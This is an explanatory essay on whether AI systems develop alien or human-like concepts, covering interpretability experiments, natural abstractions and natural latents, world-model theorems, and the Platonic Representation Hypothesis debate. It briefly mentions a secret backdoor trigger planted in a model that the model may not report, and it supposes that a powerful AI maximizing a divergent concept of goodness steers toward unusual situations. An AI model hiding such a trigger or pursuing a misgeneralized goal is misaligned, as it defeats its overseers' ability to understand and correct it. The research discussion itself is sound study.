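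A network of twenty units, each either on or off, has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. The number of possible distinctions among those states has 315,653 digits. The number of texts of up to a thousand characters that can be written with a hundred different symbols has 2,001 digits. Even if each text described a different distinction, nearly all the distinctions would have no description that short. Pierucci and colleagues use a theorem of Georg Cantor's to show that, in an idealised network with infinitely many states, some distinctions have no finite description.

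But this count applies to human brains too. A brain has vastly more possible states than twenty switches, so almost every possible distinction among its states is beyond description. That doesn't show that people think mostly in concepts they cannot express, because nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary, and no brain or network uses them. The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to real machines. If a real network uses a distinction, its weights, written out in full, are a finite description of how it draws that distinction, though they may be far too long for anyone to understand.

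Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They count a distinction as a representation only if the model uses it, and they say that whether trained models have any xeno-representations is an open question for experiment. They add that researchers mostly look for familiar concepts, so the failure to find alien ones is only weak evidence that none exist. That failure is also no evidence that alien concepts do exist.

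Locating a representation is different from saying what it means. Researchers could know where in a network a state occurs, which inputs produce it and what changes when they suppress it, and still be unable to say what it stands for. A candidate for an untranslatable concept would have to appear reliably across many contexts, and altering it would have to change behaviour. Attempts to describe it would also have to keep failing or changing while the state stayed the same.

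One hypothetical example is a state in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model's category might be narrower in a way that we cannot specify.

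This would be a partial failure of translation, since people understand every item on the list. It might also be temporary. Russian has different basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers who learn Russian learn to use them. Someone who studied enough examples of the model's category might learn to apply it too. A concept would be untranslatable in a stronger sense only if no amount of teaching could give it to us, as with relativity for the people in Nagel's example. An unexplained state in a network could represent either kind of concept, and researchers could not tell which until they had tried hard to learn it.

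### Attempts at translation

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught invented words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. For each word, they added one new list of numbers to the model's vocabulary and adjusted those numbers until requests containing the word produced answers with a chosen property. They left the rest of the model unchanged. The seven properties included being one sentence long, being flattering and being wrong. On average, the invented words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the examples it learned from.

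They then asked Gemma what the words meant. They tested each explanation by putting it into the request in place of the invented word and checking whether the answers still had the property. Gemma's longer explanations closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, although nobody had trained it to explain the words. The best single-word synonyms closed only 39 per cent.

For the word that meant a one-sentence answer, Gemma's suggested synonyms included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on the models but makes no sense to people. Although this use of the word is alien, the concept it produces is brevity, which people understand.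 Both models come from Google, so they may have learned this use from similar training data.

In another of the seven results, the invented word meant an answer that used the word "like" far too often. Gemma followed the invented word fully, but its own explanation of it closed only 32 per cent of the gap. A person could have explained the word in a sentence, so a model's failure to explain a concept is poor evidence that the concept has no translation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that models could also use new words to teach people concepts they lack. Their suggestion builds on work that taught grandmasters chess ideas from the program AlphaZero.

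Researchers at Anthropic trained copies of a language model in pairs to translate activations into words and back (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. The pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

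A pair trained like this could develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model was using. Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and according to the description, it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and shifted Claude's activations to match. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they intended.

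The descriptions are unreliable on details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. It is also unclear why the reconstructions miss some information. Some of what is missing could be distinctions that English cannot express, but the descriptions are also limited to under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the scores were still rising as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a secret trigger planted in a model, which the model may be unable to report, though a person who found it might understand it at once.

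Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can readily put into words. They measured how small changes in an activation affect the words the model is likely to produce, then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. That result is consistent with the higher scores for written descriptions, because a paragraph can describe the grammar and layout of a text, whereas this method picks out only a few single words.

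At least 90 per cent of the activity lies outside the verbal part and could include alien concepts, but the features Gurnee and colleagues examined there mostly handled grammar and bookkeeping. In one test, Claude read a sentence that needed an adjective next and correctly supplied one, though the word "adjective" was not among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked what part of speech came next, the word appeared among them. Claude had been using a concept that humans have a word for without being ready to name it, as most people do when they speak.

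## How a shared world could give different learners the same concepts

Because people and machines learn about the same world, they might form some of the same concepts even if neither learned from the other. When different learners form similar representations without copying one another, researchers call this convergence.

The world is full of regularities, and a learner has to find them to predict anything. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates that a complete description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers. But to predict where a dropped apple will land, a learner needs little more than its position and speed. No learner has room for 10²⁵ numbers, so each has a strong reason to look for a short summary that still predicts well. If there are only a few such summaries, different learners may settle on the same ones.

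*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post by a critic of this idea, describes a game in which limited memory leads a program to use categories. The player moves around a grid of 36 black and white squares and can change the colour of any square it lands on. It scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could store separate instructions for each square, so it would not need the category "top half". A program that has to be short would need that category, because it would use one rule for the top half and another for the bottom half.

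### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would supposedly come to use. In 2021 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis that natural abstractions exist and include ordinary human concepts. His post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims.

1. The world can be summarized: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains everything that matters to things far away.
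2. Humans use those summaries: they are what our everyday words and thoughts are about.
3. Other learners will use them too, including learners built very differently from us.

A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but only the angle to which it has turned affects the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a closed box, which he explains again in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows, so a slightly unsure observer soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, those three quantities are all anyone can use to predict the gas. Wentworth argues that this would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person.

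The gas example is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the third, but the second doesn't follow from it. People judged heat by touch for thousands of years, and touch is a poor guide to temperature. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. So people may not use an excellent summary until they learn it from science.

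Wentworth proposed a different test for each claim. Researchers could simulate a physical system in detail and calculate how much information about one part reaches distant parts. They could then check whether people recognise the resulting summaries. To test the third claim, they could train various learners in a simulated world whose best summaries they already know, and look for those summaries inside the learners. He hoped eventually to build a tool that would find abstractions automatically in any environment. At the end of 2025 he was still working on the theory it would need.

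### Natural latents

The most exact part of that theory concerns latents. A latent is something a learner doesn't observe but infers to explain what it does observe, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. For data in two parts, X₁ and X₂, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent Λ by two conditions.

The first condition is mediation. Once you know the latent, neither part of the data tells you anything more about the other:

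P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part of the data is enough, on its own, to work out the latent. In terms of entropy, almost no uncertainty about the latent remains:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

A bent coin lands heads with some unknown probability, called its bias. If you flip it in two batches of 1,000 and get 700 heads in the first, you should expect roughly 700 in the second. But if you already knew the bias was 0.7, you would expect 700 in the second batch whatever happened in the first. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. It is also redundant, because the share of heads in either batch estimates the bias with a standard error of at most √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.016. Two people who each saw a different batch would closely agree on the coin's bias.

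If each batch has only five flips, mediation still holds, since the flips are still independent once you know the bias. But the standard error can now be as large as √(0.25 ÷ 5), or about 0.22. A coin with a bias of 0.7 will come up mostly tails in about one batch in six, so two people with one batch each may disagree about which way the coin is bent. Redundancy therefore fails, so the bias is no longer a natural latent of the two batches.

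Wentworth and Lorell measure failures of redundancy in bits. Suppose you want to know whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails, but you see only the second. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, you start with one bit of uncertainty. With batches of 1,000 flips, seeing the second batch leaves you with 0.058 bits on average. With batches of five, it leaves you with 0.67 bits, so most of your uncertainty remains.

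### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two learners, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same data with different latents. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts of the data.
- They divide the data into those parts in the same way.
- Each one's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts, which is the mediation condition.

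If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it, meaning that anyone who knew Bob's could calculate Alice's, however strange Bob's way of thinking was. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts of the data share. Alice's latent can be calculated from either part alone, so it is among the things they share, and Bob's latent must contain it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

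Only natural latents come with this guarantee, so the theorem's converse also holds. Bob may use the entire first batch of flips as his latent, because once he knows that batch, the second gives him no more information about it. For the guarantee to hold even then, Alice's latent must be something she could work out from the first batch alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second batch, so she must be able to work it out from that one alone too.

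When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. In the coin example, knowing the bias leaves at most twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about whether a batch came up mostly heads. For batches of five, the limit is twice 0.67, or 1.34 bits, which guarantees nothing because a yes-or-no question never involves more than one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob has a concept of bias. If he memorizes all 1,000 flips, he has enough information to calculate the bias but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners will often use natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for how the parts are related, which would help a learner with limited memory. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

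The assumption about predictions is also a strong one for an AGI, which might predict many things better than we do. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world where the AGI's predictions match ours. The mathematics has a gap too. In many real cases, the data don't completely determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a natural latent of this looser kind exists, a stricter one also exists. According to an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

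### What a competent agent must know

There is some reason to think capable systems will agree in their predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned to predict its environment accurately. Two such agents in the same environment must therefore make similar predictions.

In their setting, the environment has a fixed list of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in order. Some goals offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer who can. Suppose that on every such goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices alone allow an observer to estimate any of the environment's probabilities. If P is the true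 probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates come from goals that let the agent choose between alternatives. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door nine times in ten, and a robot has to bet on the next 200 presses. It can bet that the door will open at most 170 times, or more than 170 times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so its bet shows which one it expects. By repeating the bet with different numbers in place of 170, an observer can narrow down the probability that a press opens the door.

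If the robot does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps, the formula limits the error for this door to about 0.03. If it does that well only on goals of up to three steps, the error could be ten times as large. The formula is much less informative about rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand tries, the 201-step robot could be off by 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not know the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about them can be inferred from its choices.

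They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The real world doesn't satisfy all the assumptions either. For example, the theorem requires that every state can be reached from every other, but a broken vase can't be returned to its unbroken state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes two other assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot see everything, though the estimates are worse for the random agents. And if all states look the same to an agent, even its best choices may not depend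 on the probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a related result showing that an agent able to cope with many changes to how its environment works must have learned roughly what causes what.

We can't tell from any of this which concepts an agent uses. The researchers supply the list of states, and Richens and colleagues say they are not trying to recover the agent's own model of the world. Suppose the weather is always either wet or dry, and either cold or warm. One agent keeps track of whether it is wet and whether it is cold. Another keeps track of whether it is wet and whether the day is "mixed", meaning either wet and warm or dry and cold. If the second agent knows that today is wet and mixed, it can work out that today is warm. The two agents always make the same predictions, but the second has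 no separate representation of cold.

Natural latents give some reason to favour the first agent's concepts. A thermometer in the garden and another on the roof each show whether it is cold, but telling whether the day is mixed also requires a rain gauge. So "cold", unlike "mixed", is a natural latent of the two readings. *The Plan* says the two conditions can sometimes break a large summary into components in this way. But Wentworth acknowledges there that the conditions determine much more about what information a learner needs than about how it will represent that information.

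### Grue emeralds

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how experience could ever favour one concept over another. In his example, a thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are green, the first one that miners dig up in 2100 will be green, and if all are grue, it will be blue.

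Whether a concept's definition mentions a date depends on which words a learner starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the concept is contrived. Goodman made this point by defining "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". According to Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, the lesson is that learners need constraints on which patterns to extend to new cases.

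Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the learners' predictions agree, so it does not help here. Someone who thinks in terms of "green" and someone who thinks in terms of "grue" make different predictions about emeralds in 2100.

A better reply is that "green" is easier to use than "grue". A light sensor alone can detect green, but detecting grue also requires a clock. A learner with limited resources will leave out the clock, whatever language it speaks. This gives people, animals and networks with cameras a common reason to prefer "green". It doesn't rule out every concept that depends on a date, because some are useful, such as "legal tender", which applies to a banknote only until the day the central bank withdraws it.

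Some constraints may come from experience. Children learn that balls are round, but they also learn that objects in the same category usually share a shape, and they apply this to objects they have never seen. Psychologists call such a general lesson an overhypothesis. Cacioli trained small language models on artificial text in which shape was the reliable feature. Across 120 training runs, the models could retrieve the examples they had seen but did not learn the general lesson. The largest model had only 25.6 million parameters, so the result may not apply to modern systems, but it shows that a learner can miss a regularity that is present in its data.

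### Senses and goals

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce over accurate ones. He and his colleagues support this with simulations of evolution and a mathematical theorem. He compares the objects we see to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the computer's workings.

Imagine an animal that drinks from pools containing one to six measures of salt, with each amount equally common. It thrives on three or four measures, and it can see only two colours. If the three least salty kinds of pool look blue and the three saltiest look red, a pool of either colour will be good one time in three. If instead the pools with three or four measures look blue and all the others look red, the animal can always find a good pool by choosing blue. Evolution will favour the second way of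 seeing, although it makes the least salty pools look the same as the saltiest.

One reply is that the example depends on the animal having a single need. Suppose it also needs weak pools when it is ill and very salty ones when it is feeding its young. It must now tell all three kinds apart, and a sense that tracks the amount of salt would serve all three needs. Even then, it only has to notice differences that matter to at least one of its needs. The world-model theorem also lends some support to this reply, since it applies to agents with varied long-range goals and not to those that care only about the next moment. An AGI would have to do most kinds of human work, so it should be less like the animal with one need.

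Hoffman's argument is a stronger objection to Wentworth's second claim, that human concepts are the summaries best suited to the structure of the world. "Edible" is a useful category for creatures that eat, but a machine that learned about the world without learning from people would have little reason to group mushrooms with honey.

*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar point about artificial learners. If the grid game awards points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle, the player needs the categories "edge" and "middle" but not "top half". A learner with a black-and-white camera may never form a concept of blue. The post argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are similar to each other, and that the world has little to do with it.

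A commenter on the post defends the hypothesis by arguing that these learners are too limited to test it fairly. Humans cannot see radio waves, but they found uses for the concept as they became more capable. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A weak learner uses some of them, and a sufficiently general and capable one will need nearly all.

Another commenter imagines both players on the same board. Each now has to predict the other's moves, so the first has a reason to learn "edge" and the second to learn "top half". An AGI working among people would also have to predict what they do, so it would have good reason to learn human concepts whatever its own goals were. It might use those concepts for little besides predicting people, just as biologists who know how honeybees dance to tell each other about food use that knowledge to understand bees rather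 than to find their own food.

### The world as humans record it

According to an objection from 2026, neural networks do often come to represent things alike, but this doesn't tell us much about the structure of reality. Image models learn from photographs, which record the light that human eyes can see and show things that people find interesting. Text is even more selective. If two networks both have a concept of a car, this may only be because people photograph cars and write about them. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people designed the instruments that produce them to measure what they thought was important. The networks may therefore be converging on the human-scale world as humans have recorded it.

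The same objection casts doubt on the gas example. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists have to group its possible states, and the molecules' motion doesn't determine how fine the groups should be. Physicists also use different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together smoothly. A model that learned only from quantum simulations might form concepts with no counterpart among everyday things like cars and dogs.

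The point about entropy is easier to answer, because Wentworth's argument depends on the gas's energy, number of molecules and volume, which stay the same however anyone groups the states. Physicists also began with human eyes and hands and still learned to think about atoms and galaxies, so a learner that starts at one scale isn't confined to it. The point about data is harder to dismiss, since the gas and coin examples don't show whether networks represent cars similarly because of what cars are like or because of how people photograph them.

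For an AGI that learns from human data, this objection is a reason to expect human-like concepts. The disagreement is about how long the AGI would keep them. If networks learn these concepts because of how the world is structured, they should keep learning them however developers train them. But if networks absorb a human point of view from human records, an AGI that collected its own data with its own instruments could drift away from it.

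### Sharks, dolphins and squid

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis, in which learners arrive at the same concepts if they have similar data, face similar pressures and try to do similar things, and if there are not too many good solutions. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but much the same shape, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same seas but look nothing like sharks, because the shark's body plan depends on having a spine, which evolved only once, and squid don't have one.

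Two learners should then share more concepts the more their circumstances have in common. The post predicts that aliens anywhere in our universe would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects and causes. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have categories like liquids, containers, paths and tools. Only aliens that studied the Earth or learned from human data would be likely to have the concepts of chairs, money and promises.

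Wentworth's hypothesis and the weaker one both predict that similar networks with similar training will agree, so finding such agreement doesn't help us choose between them. If Wentworth is right, highly capable learners with different designs, senses and goals should still end up with much the same concepts, whereas under the weaker hypothesis they may well not. Wentworth's defender in the earlier exchange says that a lack of convergence under different goals and pressures would be clear evidence against his hypothesis.

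On the weaker hypothesis, learners that seem to agree may also disagree in harder cases, as when an adversarial example makes a network misjudge a picture that looks unchanged to us. The post's main concern is moral concepts. An AI's concept of goodness could match ours in every ordinary situation and still differ in unusual ones. A powerful system that tried to maximize "goodness" might steer towards those unusual situations.

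Some readers doubted that the two hypotheses are distinct. One, commenting on the convergent abstraction hypothesis, pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because physics restricts how anything can fly, so the similar wings and the physics behind them are parts of the same phenomenon. Another argued that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to almost every learner. If so, the hypotheses nearly coincide for concepts such as number and solid object. They could still lead to different predictions about promises, which might matter only to a learner that has to deal with people. To settle this, researchers would have to compare capable learners with different senses, goals and sources of data, but most of the networks they have compared so far learned from much the same human photographs and text.

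## Whether separately trained networks come to represent things alike

Researchers who compare networks trained by different teams usually find that the networks represent some of the same things as similar, and this overlap is often greater among better networks. They disagree about how extensive the overlap is and how much of it comes from the way they measure it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

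*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by proposing that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world.

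"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to come to represent things alike. First, each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so few will work for many tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from teapots could rely on fur alone, but one that must also tell dogs from wolves could not. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so if there is a best representation, they are more likely to come close to it. Third, networks favour simple solutions, which should keep a large network from using its spare capacity on a complicated solution of its own.

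Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized case in which two networks must agree exactly. Each network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best representation for this task makes the similarity of two observations, a and b, equal to the following quantity, give or take a constant:

log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures then occur together as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

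Real pictures and sentences don't carry exactly the same information. A caption leaves out some of what a person sees in a total solar eclipse, and somebody's belief in freedom of speech doesn't show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how far networks trained on them can agree. In line with this, they found that language models agreed better with vision networks when the captions were more detailed. They also looked at which colours occur together in photographs, and got roughly the same human-like arrangement of colours that language models learn from text.

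Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from existing networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many of 19 image tasks resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied more. The researchers then showed vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures. But the highest match score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

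### Two measures of agreement

That score comes from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. Researchers choose a number, k, and list the k items closest to each item in one network, then do the same for the other network. The score is the share of neighbours that an item's two lists have in common, averaged over all the items.

Suppose that a vision network and a language model each receive eight items, and that k is 1.

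| Item | Nearest in the vision network | Nearest in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat |
| Wolf | Dog | Lynx |
| Cat | Lynx | Dog |
| Lynx | Cat | Wolf |
| Cup | Mug | Mug |
| Mug | Cup | Cup |
| Plate | Bowl | Bowl |
| Bowl | Plate | Plate |

The vision network pairs animals that look alike, while the language model pairs the two pets and the two wild animals. The networks give the same neighbour for four of the eight items, so the score is 0.5. If k is 3 and both networks separate the animals from the crockery, each animal's neighbours in both networks are the other three animals. The score is then 1, although the networks still differ on which animal is most like a dog.

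Two unrelated networks would share some neighbours by chance. If there are n items, each network picks an item's k nearest neighbours from the other n − 1. Each neighbour on one network's list therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other's, and this is also the expected score. In the example, it is 1/7, or 0.14, when k is 1, and 3/7, or 0.43, when k is 3. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so their chance level was 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that, but it means the two networks shared fewer than two in every ten neighbours.

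The other main measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares all the similarities at once, including those between things as different as dogs and teapots. For each network, researchers make a table of the similarity between every two items. They calculate each similarity by multiplying the two lists of activations number by number and adding up the products. They then shift the values so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two resulting tables,

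CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers the whole table. Two tables score 1 if one is a multiple of the other.

The two measures can differ sharply because the nearest-neighbour score measures local agreement and CKA measures global agreement. Suppose a network places six items along a line, with dog and wolf at 0 and 1, cup and mug at 10 and 11, and boat and ship at 20 and 21. A second network swaps the cup and mug with the boat and ship. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1 when k is 1. But dog is closer to cup in the first network and closer to boat in the second, and CKA is only 0.25.

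### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on measures of representational similarity for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers make up each activation. In a very wide network, most unrelated items have a similarity close to zero, so the table of similarities has large values along the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. Any two tables like that get a high CKA score, even if the networks have nothing in common. Width doesn't change the chance level of the nearest-neighbour measure, which depends only on k and n.

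The other reason is depth. Nobody knows beforehand which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every layer with every other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 scores, and comparing two 40-layer networks gives 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items. They keep the pictures in order but pair them with the wrong captions at random, so that any agreement left must be luck. They then recalculate the entire score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. This gives them a threshold, t, that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

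(s − t) ÷ (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but agreement about the exact distances between neighbours disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle. It holds that networks are converging on which items are near each other, and that there is little evidence that they are converging on the whole arrangement.

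In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation of why neighbours might match when the overall arrangement does not. They suggest that a network represents each thing roughly as a sum of its attributes, so that "dog" combines something like "furry", "four-legged" and "tame". Different networks learn the same attributes but weight them differently. This changes the distances between things, but within limits, things that share many attributes stay close together. When they extracted such attributes from a variety of networks, the attributes usually agreed better across networks than the original activations did.

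They also found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. A network has fewer examples of a rare word to learn from, so its representation of that word contains more error. If this holds generally, measurements of agreement on common things will overstate agreement on things that rarely appear in the training data.

### Whether anything global is shared

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that switching from a nearest-neighbour measure to CKA changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links the two closest items, then the next closest pair not already connected by a chain of links, and so on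 until everything is connected. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

In the example with six items, both networks link dog with wolf, cup with mug, and boat with ship. The first network then links wolf with cup and mug with boat, while the second links wolf with boat and ship with cup. The networks share three of their five links, which gives a score of 0.6.

You et al. found that this kind of agreement also remains after the correction and generally rises with the ability of the networks. They made the test stricter by giving less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the networks. A link whose length differed by 10 per cent counted for 0.91 under a tolerant setting, but for less than 0.0001 under a stricter one. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of better networks shrank. This also happened for nearest neighbours,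 so exact distances seem to matter more than whether the measure is local or global.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) questioned both this finding and the correction before it. Any set of links made in this way must include a link from each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example are of that kind, as were about 88 per cent of the shared links in the real networks the paper examined, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. The networks' remaining links overlapped more than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap was greater for larger networks.

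Their objection to the correction concerns the search for the best layers. For a single pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling is

√(d₁ × d₂) ÷ (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ measure how many independent directions the activations in each layer spread across. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01 if both layers spread across 10 directions, and about 0.49 if they spread across 500. The highest real score might come from a pair of layers with a low chance level, while the threshold depends mostly on the pair with the highest. The correction can then deduct far more luck from a score than the score contained.

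In LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

The question could still be settled either way, because the trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 provided only three model sizes, too few to rule out coincidence. In another family, a different standard way of preparing the activations reversed the trends in both CKA and nearest neighbours. None of these papers denies that vision and language networks agree about neighbours more than chance would predict, but most of the evidence comes from the same thousand or so pictures and captions.

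### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car might have the same nearest neighbour in two networks because there is only one other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision network, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. With 10 neighbours, the score between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the fall was not just a result of having more items.

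When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement did not fall as the collection grew. Similarly, in the example with eight items, a score with k at 3 shows only that both networks tell animals from crockery, while a score with k at 1 shows whether they agree about which animals are most alike. Vision and language networks seem to share the broad categories but not the finer distinctions within them. Shi and colleagues object that the fall in the score is at least partly due to the measure, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer and harder to tell apart. The networks could still share mainly coarse structure, but the objection suggests that agreement falls less than the score does.

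Agreement improved as captions became more detailed, but levelled off once they were 100 to 250 words long, well below the agreement between two vision networks. Better language models may not close this gap either. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge agreed less with vision networks than expected from the earlier trend.

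Two networks that learn about the same world may not draw the same fine distinctions if one learns from pictures and the other from text. So an AGI with senses that people lack might share our category of cars but differ from us on which cars are alike.

### Molecules and simulated worlds

Photographs and captions mostly show the world at a human scale, but some networks learn from other kinds of data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of symbols and others as the positions of its atoms. Even so, some of these models had representations more alike than those of vision and language networks. The better a materials model predicted energy, the more its representations resembled those of the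 best model.

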